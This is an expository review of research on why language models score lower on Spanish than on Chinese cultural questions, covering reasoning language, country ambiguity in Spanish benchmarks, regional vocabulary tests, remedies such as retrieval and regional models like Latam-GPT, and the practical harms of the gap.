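When the models reason in English, they do equally well on Chinese and Spanish problems, so they must understand both languages about equally well. Forcing them to reason in Spanish lowers their scores by an average of 15.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for Chinese. A benchmark that makes a model reason in the language of the question could therefore create a Chinese–Spanish gap even on questions unrelated to culture.

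On general-knowledge questions, forcing a model to reason in Spanish lowers its score by about 5 points, much less than in mathematics. Forcing it to reason in Chinese lowers its score by about 3 points, slightly more than in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found almost no average loss when they forced the language instead of only asking for it. The average across their eight models stayed at 58 percent in Spanish and fell from 64 to 63 percent in Chinese. The Spanish comparison is less clear because some of the models had already been reasoning in Spanish when asked. One model, R1-Llama-70B, rose from 68 to 79 percent in Spanish.

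A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to its internal computation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning at different points in 11 languages and checked whether the model could already give the right answer. It often could, especially in languages with a lot of data. The answer developed through the model's layers in a similar way across languages, close to the pattern for English. A model that writes its steps in Spanish may therefore still work out much of the answer through an English-centered process.

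### Does reasoning in the local language help with culture?

Reasoning in English is risky for cultural questions. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models generally reason better in English but sometimes make mistakes when they translate the question. A model that translates "Día de la Candelaria" as "Candlemas" may then recall candles or French pancakes instead of tamales.

Tam and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the local language benefits cultural tasks, but their results only weakly support this. They tested models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about many countries, and forced them to reason in each country's most common language. They report average gains for only two regions, 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. The larger gain is surprising because the most common language in Australia and New Zealand is English, so either the difference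 is noise or something other than the language changed.

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) report better evidence in *x1*, for which they trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question. All five models improved on CulturalBench and a test about food customs. The researchers argue that reasoning in a language associated with the culture helps a model recall what it knows, and that larger models keep this advantage. However, the gains were 1.9 and 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B and only 0.7 points on both tests for Qwen3-32B, so the advantage may be small in a large model. Both tests are in English, so they don't show what would happen with Spanish questions.

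*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) reports the opposite result for Japanese. A model trained to reason in Japanese did worse than comparable models on tests of Japanese culture. Any benefit of reasoning in a culture's own language may be too small to make up for weaker reasoning in that language. The mathematics results suggest that the loss from reasoning in Spanish could be large in small models and negligible in some larger ones.

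### Why reasoning helped more in Chinese

The table breaks down the Qwen3-8B comparison in *CultureScope* by culture and query language. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that disappeared when reasoning was on.

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture, in Chinese | 83.8 | 89.3 | +5.5 | 34% |
| Chinese culture, in English | 77.9 | 79.6 | +1.7 | 8% |
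| Spanish culture, in Spanish | 71.3 | 73.4 | +2.1 | 7% |
| Spanish culture, in English | 82.7 | 83.4 | +0.7 | 4% |

*CultureScope* proposes that reasoning helps only when the model has had enough training text in the language. This is sensible, because reasoning can't produce the word "tamales" if the model has never encountered the custom.

The English rows don't fit this explanation well, because English has the most training data but the smallest gains in the table. Missing knowledge can't explain the small gains either, at least for Spanish culture, since the model already answered 83 percent of the questions about it correctly without reasoning.

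The language the model reasons in may also explain the difference. If Qwen3-8B reasoned in Chinese about Chinese questions and in English about all the others, it would have used the culture's own language only in the first row, which would explain why the other three rows look alike. But nobody has published which language it reasoned in on these questions, and the larger Qwen3-30B often used English whatever the language of the question.

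The difference between the Chinese and Spanish gains could also be due to chance, since it is 3.4 points with a margin of error of up to 6.6. The margin is probably smaller because the model answered the same questions twice, but the difference would still be weak evidence for any explanation.

The broader point in *CultureScope*, that reasoning can't replace cultural knowledge, has better support elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The Qwen-based model scored about 20 points higher than the Llama-based one on grade-school mathematics, but about 19 points lower on both cultural tests. Since both had learned to reason from R1, the difference on the cultural tests more likely comes from what their base models had learned before.

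## Which Spanish-speaking culture do the tests ask about?

Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, and a question about "Spanish culture" can have a different right answer in each. Most Chinese questions in these tests assume mainland China. Some of the gap between Chinese and Spanish scores could come from which countries the Spanish questions are about, or from answer keys that accept only one country's answer. The choice of country changes scores, often by several points, but it can't account for DeepSeek-R1's widest gaps. It also doesn't explain the Chinese lead in *CultureScope*, whose Spanish questions are mostly about Spain, the Spanish-speaking country on which models usually score highest.

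### One question, three right answers

Suppose a test asks in Spanish when Mother's Day is, without naming a country. It is the first Sunday in May in Spain, 10 May in Mexico, and the third Sunday in October in Argentina. A model that knows all three dates still has to guess which one the writer had in mind. If the answer key has only the Mexican date, a model that answers for Spain gets no credit.

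Multiple choice can make this worse, because writers look for plausible wrong options and the dates from other Spanish-speaking countries are ideal.

The loss is easy to estimate. Let a be the share of questions a model would get right if the country were always clear, q the share of questions with a missing country that changes the answer, and m the chance that the model picks the country in the key. Then

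score = a × (1 − q × (1 − m)).

A model might get 60 percent of the questions right if each one made clear which country it was about. If a fifth of the questions are ambiguous and the model picks the right country for half of those, its score falls to 54 percent.

### What the test writers had in mind

SAGE is the most exposed to this problem. Guo and colleagues chose Spanish partly because it has so many speakers, and they don't name a country for the Spanish set. One scenario contrasts the Mid-Autumn Festival with Día de los Muertos, best known as a Mexican holiday, while the introduction uses Spanish dining etiquette as an example. They list the languages their experts work in but not where the experts come from.

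To pass review, a question had to use symbols or practices that native speakers of "the target culture" would commonly recognize. That rule is hard to apply when nobody has specified the culture. SAGE has scenarios about what a butterfly means at a mourning ritual. In parts of Mexico, people link the monarch butterflies that arrive around the Día de los Muertos with the souls of the dead. A reviewer from Seville might not recognize this association and could reject a question that a reviewer from Michoacán would accept.

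*CultureScope* refers to "Spanish-speaking cultural contexts", but its prompt for extracting facts from Spanish web pages uses the phrase "cultura española", which normally means the culture of Spain. The tests also include some other material. For example, a question about an exchange student in Spain draws on a statement about chores in "Hispanic households", a phrase that in English usually refers to families of Latin American origin in the United States.

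Most of MultiNRC's published Spanish examples about culture contain a clue to the country, such as Cancún or the Malvinas. The clue can be subtle. One question mentions only "the National Team" and a coach, Miguel Mejía Barón, so the model has to know that he coached Mexico.

A place name can also be essential to the answer. In another question, a refrigerator in Tijuana costs 20,000 pesos including sales tax. The buyer makes 12 payments, each equal to the tax in that price, and then gets back the tax on the total. Tijuana is in a border zone where the rate is 8 percent instead of Mexico's usual 16. The tax in the price is 1,481.48 pesos, so the payments add up to 17,777.78. The official answer, 16,355.56, subtracts 8 percent of that total. But if the total includes tax, as the original price did, the refund should be 8/108 of it, which leaves 16,460.91. A model that knows the local rate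 and calculates the tax consistently could therefore be marked wrong.

Fabbri and colleagues note that both Spanish and Chinese vary by region and dialect, but acknowledge that they did not analyze this variation. They also don't break down the results by the writers' countries. The BLEnD quiz accounts for differences between countries better because each country has its own answer key.

### Models usually do best on Spain

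In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) compared Spain with Latin America directly. They collected Wikipedia articles from categories such as "Cultura de Chile", and a sociologist helped remove irrelevant categories. A language model then wrote a question about each article, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Many of the questions name a place. One is about which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat *ñoquis* (the 29th).

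The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Spanish, followed by Spain's lead, in points, on the Spanish questions and on their English translations. PatagonIA is a model specialized in Chilean Spanish.

| Model | Spain | Latin America | Spain's lead in Spanish | Spain's lead in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 81.5 | +6.5 | +6.9 |
| Mistral-large | 87.6 | 85.4 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
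| Mistral-medium | 87.1 | 83.9 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| PatagonIA | 86.9 | 82.0 | +4.9 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-small | 84.3 | 78.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3 | 83.7 | 75.8 | +7.9 | +8.4 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 81.0 | 71.6 | +9.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.1 | 68.8 | +10.3 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.0 | 69.2 | +6.8 | +16.0 |

All nine models did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America, by an average of 6.3 points in Spanish and 7.5 in English. Because the lead remains when the questions are in English, Latin American vocabulary can't be the main reason for it. In Spanish, the lead averages 9.2 points for the three Chinese models (two from the Qwen family and Kimi) and 4.9 for the other six. The larger lead would fit a shortage of Latin American text in the Chinese models' training data.

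The questions about Spain may also be easier. Karmim and colleagues followed Wikipedia's subcategories five levels down for Latin America but only three for Spain, because Spain had so many articles. Articles in the higher-level categories are probably about better-known things. The Latin American average depends mainly on a few large countries, with 4,893 articles linked to Mexico and 180 to Honduras.

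Vocabulary tests show a similar preference for Spain. In *It's the same but not the same*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) told nine models that they came from a particular region and gave them 30 multiple-choice questions about grammar and words. For example, a Mexican is more likely than a Spaniard to say *córrele* instead of *corre* for "run". The table shows the number of correct answers for six of the seven varieties.

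| Variety | GPT-4o | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 | 22.7 |
| Chile | 24 | 16.6 |
| Caribbean mainland | 22 | 15.4 |
| Mexico and Central America | 21 | 14.8 |
| Andes | 21 | 13.7 |
| Antilles | 21 | 13.6 |

Mexico's low position is surprising because it has more Spanish speakers than any other country, but 30 questions are too few to rank the Latin American varieties on such small differences.

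A reasonable reader can disagree even with experts on regional Spanish about the right answer. For Spain, the answer key lists *este agua* ("this water"), which many people say, although grammar books recommend *esta agua*. About 88 percent of the models chose the textbook form and were marked wrong. For the verb "to stand up", the published key lists Chile under both options.

### A larger vocabulary test, and a puzzle about Chile

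*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested ten models using a database in which local linguists had marked the common words for 934 things in each country. In one task, the model had to say whether a person from a given country would use a given word. In the other, it had to choose all the words usual in a country from a list, and more than one could be right.

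Eight models scored highest on Spain in the first test, and nine did in the second. In the yes/no test, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.799 for Spain, compared with 0.739 for Mexico, 0.737 for Argentina and 0.406 for Chile. F1 rises when a model accepts the right words and falls when it accepts wrong ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Chile also came last for every model in the second test. This seems to conflict with Mayor-Rocher and colleagues' result, where GPT-4o got nine of ten vocabulary questions right for Chile. Ten questions is a very small sample, and it may have covered only famous Chilean words. But when a strong model scores below random guessing for one country and does reasonably well on its neighbors, that is also a reason to check the country's labels. Kawasaki himself warns that the annotations may contribute to the differences between countries.

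### Do models answer as if everyone came from Spain?

A high score for Spain may mean that a model knows more about Spain, or that it gives Spain's answer whichever country the question is about. Kawasaki's multiple-choice scores show how the second habit would look. The score starts from the Jaccard coefficient,

J = words in both sets / words in either set,

where one set is the model's answer and the other is the key. He then corrects for the overlap expected by chance, E:

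adjusted score = (J − E) / (1 − E).

The database lists six words for "car". The usual one in Spain is *coche*, while Argentina has *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. A model that always answers *coche* gets a perfect 1 for Spain. For Argentina, J is 1/3 and E is 1/7, so the adjusted score is 0.22, even though the answer is incomplete rather than wrong.

Equatorial Guinea provides some evidence of such a habit. It has the least Spanish text online of the 21 countries, and it came last on average in the yes/no test. But it came third in the multiple-choice test, where models may do well by choosing Spain's words, because its vocabulary is close to Spain's. Across all 21 countries, distance from Spain in vocabulary usually predicted multiple-choice scores better than the amount of text from each country did. For the yes/no test, the amount of text was usually the better predictor. These correlations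 cover only 21 countries, so they are suggestive at best.

In some mistakes, models chose words from outside Spain. When asked what someone from the Caribbean mainland would call beans, models chose *frijoles*, the usual word in Mexico, or *alubias*, a word from Spain, instead of *caraotas*. When asked what someone from Spain would call a friend, some chose the Latin American *pana* or *compa* instead of *colega*.

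*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines a model that handles images as well as text. Researchers identified neurons linked to each of seven Spanish-speaking countries and switched them off. Switching off Mexico's neurons lowered accuracy on questions about Mexico by 6.8 points, and the equivalent drop for Chile was 5.1 points. But switching off one country's neurons often changed 7.5 to 12 percent of the answers about another country, compared with 12 percent of the answers about Chile when Chile's own neurons were off. The model seems to have some knowledge specific to each country and a good deal that it uses for several.

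Models also tend to make societies look too similar. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' estimates of everyday norms differed less than half as much across 90 societies as the survey results did. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Those prompts were in English, so the default in Spanish could well be different.

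### Chinese cultures vary too

Chinese questions can be ambiguous in the same way. Teachers' Day is on 10 September in mainland China and on 28 September in Taiwan. The word 土豆 means "potato" in the mainland but often "peanut" in Taiwan. China's regions and ethnic minorities have their own customs, as do Chinese-speaking communities abroad.

MultiNRC contains some of this variety. One question is about a wedding date considered lucky in Chaoshan, a region of Guangdong province. In another, a grandmother gives her year of birth using the Republic of China calendar, which people in Taiwan still use. But none of the three main tests gives separate scores for different Chinese-speaking places, so nobody can tell whether a model with a high Chinese score also does well on questions beyond standard mainland culture. The Chinese cultural questions in *The Masked Advantage* come largely from mainland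 exams, where a national curriculum often determines which answer is right.

The BLEnD results suggest that scores can differ widely between places that share a language. On the Chinese questions, systems averaged about 14 points higher for Singapore than for Taiwan, even without the team whose Taiwan score was doubtful. The gap between Spain and Mexico was only about 5 points, though on the older, less trustworthy questions. So model performance doesn't necessarily vary more across Spanish-speaking cultures than across Chinese-speaking ones, and the Spanish tests may just cover more of the variety.

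### A cause of low scores or a flaw in the tests?

The diversity of the Spanish-speaking world can lower scores in two ways. Text in Spanish is spread over many countries, so a model may know little about Bolivia. A model may also know the Bolivian answer but be marked wrong because the answer key accepts only the Mexican one, which is a flaw in the test.

The choice of countries can also change a score even when the questions contain no mistakes. In Karmim and colleagues' test, Kimi scored 81.0 on Spain and 71.6 on Latin America. If it scored 78 on an equally hard Chinese set, its Chinese score would be about 6 points above its Latin America score and 3 points below its Spain score. Both comparisons would be correct, but neither would apply to Spanish in general.

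Ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. DeepSeek-R1's SAGE score was 37.5 percent lower in Spanish than in Chinese. If it would otherwise have done equally well in both languages, and it picked the right country half the time, the formula above implies that 75 percent of the Spanish questions were ambiguous. On MultiNRC's cultural questions, the original DeepSeek-R1's loss was 74 percent, which would require an impossible 148 percent of the questions to be ambiguous. The average loss across the 14 models and settings in MultiNRC would require 58 percent, which is implausible because so many of the published questions contain a clue to the country.

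*CultureScope* is further evidence against diversity as the main explanation, because models score higher on Chinese than on Spanish there even though most of the Spanish questions are about the country where they should do best.

### How to separate the two

A better test would use questions whose answers differ between countries, each posed with and without the country's name. It would score answers to the version without a name twice, first against one country's answer and then against every valid answer. For a question about the date of Mother's Day, the second scoring would accept the dates in Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

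If the score rises a lot under the second marking, the narrow answer key was lowering the model's score. If the model still gives the wrong date when the question names Argentina, ambiguity isn't the problem. Researchers could also check whether its wrong answers for Argentina are right for Spain or Mexico, which would measure the default directly. Kawasaki's data should already allow this check for vocabulary.

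The Chinese half of the test would also need questions about the mainland, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Local people in each place should answer the questions too. If Argentines do well on questions about Argentina but badly on unlabeled "Spanish" questions written by Mexicans, the unlabeled questions are really about Mexico. If the model still scored lower on Spanish when the questions were well matched and named a place, and local people did equally well on both halves, that would be much better evidence that the model itself falls short.

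## What narrows the gap?

The Chinese–Spanish gap can shrink because a model's Spanish score rises or because its Chinese score falls, but only a higher Spanish score is an improvement. The gap can also widen while both scores rise, as it did when SAGE's prompts included an explanation of the cultural concept. Remedies are therefore best judged by their effect on the Spanish score. Retrieval and better training data look most promising by that measure, but the evidence is thin because researchers have tested most remedies on other languages or on questions in English.

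### Putting the facts in the prompt

A model that has never learned about a custom can still answer a question about it if the prompt describes the custom. *CultureScope* tested this by placing zero, one, two or three statements about the culture above the question. Models did worse with a little information than with none. They improved only when the prompt contained enough information, and the amount needed varied by model. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

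A single fact can mislead a model, as one of the published questions suggests. A friend comments on family roles in Spain, and the right answer is that the comment reflects a stereotype. The question draws on three statements: more Spanish women now combine careers with family duties, daughters in Hispanic households do more chores than sons, and women traditionally do most of the housework. A model given only the last statement may well answer that the friend is right. Arif and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their models tended to accept whatever norm the prompt stated.

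The experiment is also close to a best case, because the researchers could choose from a collection of relevant statements. A user who could supply the right facts would rarely need to ask the question.

Retrieval moves this work to a program, which searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Suppose a model scores s₀ without help, s₊ with a good passage and s₋ with a poor one, and the program finds a good passage with probability r. Then

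score with retrieval = r × s₊ + (1 − r) × s₋,

and retrieval helps only if

r > (s₀ − s₋) / (s₊ − s₋).

In an invented example, a model scores 66 in both languages without help, 85 with a good passage and 60 with a poor one. The program only needs to find a good passage more than 24 percent of the time to raise the model's score, but raising the score doesn't guarantee a narrower gap. If the program succeeds for 90 percent of Chinese questions and 60 percent of Spanish ones, the model scores 82.5 in Chinese and 75 in Spanish. Retrieval has then raised the Spanish score by 9 points but created a gap of 7.5 points.

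Web search may be worse for Latin America. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with four language models that could search the web, varying the query language and the user's location to imitate locals, tourists, foreigners and people living abroad. The models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines did. But two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are small and dated, and news coverage is only a rough guide to how well a model finds pages about customs.

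Team king001 used retrieval and beat GPT-4.1 by a large margin on Ecuador in the BLEnD competition, which is the best sign that retrieval can work in Spanish. The team also used a newer model, which may explain part of the lead.

### Asking or reasoning in another language

If a model has learned the answer but fails to produce it in Spanish, the user can try asking in English. This helped the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on MultiNRC, but on Karmim and colleagues' questions about Latin America, all nine models did worse in English than in Spanish, by 2.7 points on average. The English questions were machine-translated, which may explain some of the drop.

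The x1 models keep the question as it is and change the language of the reasoning. Ye and colleagues had each model translate 200 of its own reasoning traces into 30 languages, then trained it on the translations to reason in any of them on request. Each model then gave two answers to each of 4,413 cultural questions covering 45 countries and regions, one after reasoning in English and one after reasoning in a language associated with the culture. A judge model scored how well each answer reflected the relevant cultural knowledge, and the researchers trained each model on its better answers, dropping ties. All the training text came from the models themselves, so the method should mainly help them use what they already know.

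The largest gain was on CulturalBench, where a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 38.6 to 49.0 percent.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the choice of reasoning language. The two models trained on R1's answers also gained 15 to 19 points with reasoning switched off, when they had no reasoning language to choose. Qwen3-32B gained 1.7 points on CulturalBench without reasoning and 0.7 with it. Practice on cultural questions probably explains part of the improvement. Comparing these models with a control trained on the same questions but always reasoning in English would show how much.

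Ye and colleagues also checked the facts the models recalled while reasoning. The share that was correct rose from 47.7 to 53.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 45.8 to 56.7 percent for Qwen3-32B. (The paper lists the second gain as 7.9 points, but its percentages differ by 10.9.) Yet Qwen3-32B's test score barely moved, so more accurate recall doesn't always change the answer.

Spanish may also gain less than Chinese from this kind of training. Each language had 200 questions, but the Spanish ones covered eight countries, an average of 25 per country, while all the Chinese ones were about China.

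Jinnai tested a blunter approach by training a model to always reason in Japanese. He started from Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese text. He trained it on reasoning traces translated into Japanese, then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese even when the question was in English.

| Test, percent correct | Qwen3-8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
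|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgments from Japan | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Moral judgments of English speakers, in Japanese | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

On all three tests, Swallow scored higher than the original Qwen model, and CAT-Thinking scored lower than Swallow. Jinnai suspects that the training material caused the drop, because it consisted largely of mathematics, code and logic. The drop on English speakers' moral judgments supports this, since a problem specific to Japanese culture shouldn't affect them. The tests cover morality and bias rather than facts about customs, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for factual questions.

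The Japanese text seems to have been necessary for changing the reasoning language. When Jinnai gave the original Qwen3-8B the same kind of rewards, only 3 percent of its reasoning traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps. Swallow switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. Spanish may be easier, because Jinnai cites a project that moved a model's reasoning into Spanish and three other European languages with little reported loss of performance.

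### More training in one language

Further training on text in one language could improve a model's command of the language, its knowledge of the culture, or both. *The Masked Advantage* compares five models adapted this way with the average of general-purpose models in the same language. The table gives the differences in log-odds.

| Model | Language | Proficiency relative to English | Knowledge access |
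|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | +0.30 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | +0.52 | −0.16 |

Proficiency was higher in all five, but knowledge access was higher only in Greek and Polish. The paper suggests that the Greek and Polish training added cultural knowledge, while the Persian and Arabic training mostly improved the models' command of the language. On cultural questions, the two effects together gave the local language an average boost of 0.52 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 63 percent.

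These figures may make the adapted models look better than they are, because they measure each language against English. If further training worsened a model's English, its proficiency gap would narrow even if its Greek hadn't improved. This would matter less for knowledge access, since English scores should fall on both cultural and culture-free questions. The figures also compare the adapted models with other models rather than with the ones they started from. PersianMind and AceGPT may simply have started from weaker models.

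### Models built for Spanish speakers

Spanish also has adapted models. PatagonIA, the Chilean Spanish model, did about as well overall as the general model GPT-4.1-mini on Karmim and colleagues' questions about Latin America. The questions cover the whole region, so PatagonIA could still have done better than GPT-4.1-mini on those about Chile.

Latam-GPT is a much larger project, coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). Linna (2026) writes in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* that it aims to counter linguistic bias and cultural limitations in language models. Its developers continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 300 billion tokens, including a large amount of text from Latin America. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) puts the cost at US$550,000.

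CENIA released LatamGPT on 1 June 2026 without any test results. The language-model researcher vgaraujov then compared it with three other models on four tests in Spanish, in the blog post *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. Two of the tests, CHOCLO and Trueque, cover Latin American culture, and the other two cover general knowledge and grade-school mathematics.

| Test, percent correct | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
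|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General knowledge | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

vgaraujov credits the regional data for Latam-GPT's first place on CHOCLO and argues that the newer models had never seen the relevant facts. But Llama 3.1 also beats Gemma and Qwen on CHOCLO, without the regional training. Latam-GPT leads Gemma by 8.2 points, and Llama already leads it by 6.3. That leaves 1.9 points for what CENIA added.

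CHOCLO has 104,847 questions, so a difference of 1.9 points is too large to be chance. However, it comes from the same project as the model, so its questions may draw on some of the same sources as the training data. Trueque has only 500 questions, and the model's lead over Llama there is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Gemma is far ahead of both on Trueque.

Latam-GPT also scores 16 points lower than Llama on general knowledge in Spanish. vgaraujov suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. CENIA hasn't released the intermediate version that would show at which stage the loss occurred. A decline this large could also have hidden part of the cultural gain, because a model needs general ability to answer cultural questions too.

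vgaraujov, in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, argues that the project's data may be worth more than its model. Newer models soon overtake any fixed set of weights, while other developers can keep using the data for retrieval or training. Gemma's lead on Trueque supports this, since a smaller general model did better there without being built for the region.

Work on Latam-GPT continues. Microsoft will provide the project with US$250,000 in cloud computing credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”* (Barrios, 2026) reports that the national AI center in Uruguay also plans models specialized for the country.

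Spain chose to train a model from scratch. The publicly funded ALIA project (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, 2025) produced a model with 40 billion parameters. It was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages, according to the Interoperable Europe Portal. A version that follows instructions came out in December 2025 (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA*, 2025), and more than 1,000 people have since taken part in a challenge to improve it (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). ALIA would probably score higher in Spanish than in Chinese, but mainly because its training focused on European languages.

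An earlier model from the same center suggests that such projects may do more for smaller languages than for Spanish. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores:

| Language | Salamandra 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 73.1 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Basque | 65.1 | 60.4 | 64.2 |

Large developers already had plenty of Spanish text, so a public project had more to add in Basque than in Spanish. But a public project may still be able to add useful Spanish cultural data, because text about life in Spanish-speaking countries could be scarce even when Spanish text is not.

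### Which remedies leave the work to the user?

Pasting in facts, switching to English and naming the country can all raise Spanish scores, but the user has to know the facts, know English, or realize that the model may default to Spain. Long explanations also cost more in Spanish than in Chinese when a company charges by the token and its tokenizer splits Spanish into more tokens, as DeepSeek's does.

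Developers can take over some of this work, and the right remedy depends on the model. For the May 2025 DeepSeek-R1, the remedy might be better Spanish or a better choice of reasoning language. The original R1 also needed more knowledge, from retrieval or training, unless the Spanish questions were just harder.

Retrieval is quicker because developers can add it to an existing model, but it needs good local sources and a search that finds them. Training on more text about Spanish-speaking societies takes longer but would help even when the model can't search. Latam-GPT's losses are a reason to include that text in a model's original training, or to mix it with general text when adding it later.

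## Who bears the cost of the gap, and is it unfair?

Spanish speakers are harmed when a model does worse in Spanish, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how much. Researchers have large-scale evidence from everyday use for only one of the likely harms, having to switch to English, and most of it comes from Asia and Africa. They infer the other harms mainly from tests, few of which compare Spanish with Chinese. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on the standard of fairness, and the most obvious one, equal accuracy, gives some odd results.

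A wrong answer does harm only if someone asks the question, believes the answer and acts on it. Roughly,

extra harm = questions × share about culture × gap × share of extra errors that do damage.

Suppose people ask a model a million questions in Spanish, and 5 percent of them depend on culture. A gap of 15 points would then cause 7,500 extra errors. If one in fifty of those does damage, the gap causes 150 cases of damage. All the assumptions except the size of the gap are invented, and the result could easily be ten times higher or lower.

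### Worse advice

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested whether people get equally good advice in different languages. They drew on real chatbot conversations to write 20 questions about topics like sleep, retirement savings and job interviews. They had the questions translated from English into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small and medium-sized models answered each question ten times per language, producing 6,000 answers, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5.

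All five models did best in English. Their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The paper shows the average ratings only in a chart, but its significance tests indicate how large the differences are. For each model, the test ranks all the answers and produces a statistic, H. With k languages and n answers, the share of the variation in ranks that language explains is

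(H − k + 1) / (n − k).

H ranges from 611 to 929, so with six languages and 1,200 answers per model, language explains between 51 and 77 percent of the variation. That is a large share, though the weakest languages probably account for much of it.

The judge could have scored some languages more harshly than others, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers that began in English still scored higher, so the judge wasn't simply marking down Hindi text. The questions are a little less neutral than intended, since one gives a house price in "lacks", an Indian unit of 100,000.

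Jain and Chopra did not test Spanish, but its closest relative in the study, Brazilian Portuguese, was in the same group as Chinese. A large gap between Chinese and Spanish in general advice would therefore be surprising, though this may not hold for cultural tasks.

Studies of medical advice give mixed results. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* covers 276 answers to questions about diabetes. Reviewers found harmful or contradictory advice in 13.8 percent of the Arabic answers and 8.0 percent of the English ones. The 5.8-point difference is within the margin of error of about 7 points, and ChatGPT gave more harmful answers in English than in Arabic. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* reports slightly higher accuracy in English than in Arabic or Chinese for dental emergencies. But in *Large Language Models in Patient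 Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did about equally well in English and Chinese.

Of these studies, only an earlier test cited by *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* includes Spanish. In that test, answers in English were rated higher than answers in Hindi, Chinese or Spanish. The studies rated answers and did not follow patients, so any injury to patients is inferred.

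A chatbot can also give an answer that is correct for a country other than the user's. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics like taxes and unemployment insurance, none of which named a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3 percent of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could therefore get confident advice about China's system.

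Spanish could be riskier than Chinese here because so many countries use it, but Wang and Suresh did not test Spanish or measure harm. They do cite a report from the 2026 tax season in which Canadian accountants had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules. This is some evidence of the problem in real use, but it also shows that the problem can affect English speakers.

### Stereotypes and wrong accounts of a culture

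In an October 2026 study, Spliethöver and colleagues asked models to decide whether each of 728 short statements was a recognized stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. All the statements were stereotypes, labeled with the places where people recognize them.

All four models far too often attributed prejudices to a society that doesn't hold them. When Spliethöver and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 in English about the United States, it correctly rejected only 13 percent of the stereotypes that aren't recognized there. Mistral rejected 20.5 percent when prompted in English and 42.2 percent when prompted in Chinese. GPT-5.2, the largest of the four, had the worst overall score in seven of the nine combinations of country and prompt language.

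Scores were higher for China because more of the statements are recognized stereotypes there, so a model that answers yes to nearly everything gets more of them right. The higher scores therefore don't indicate better cultural knowledge. The developer's region made no clear difference to the scores. Extra training on Dutch material unrelated to stereotypes raised Qwen's score for the Netherlands from 0.21 to 0.31, which suggests that developers can narrow the gap.

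A moderation tool built on such a model would likely block harmless text or misdescribe a culture to its own members. Spliethöver and colleagues tested classification, though, and did not observe such a tool in use.

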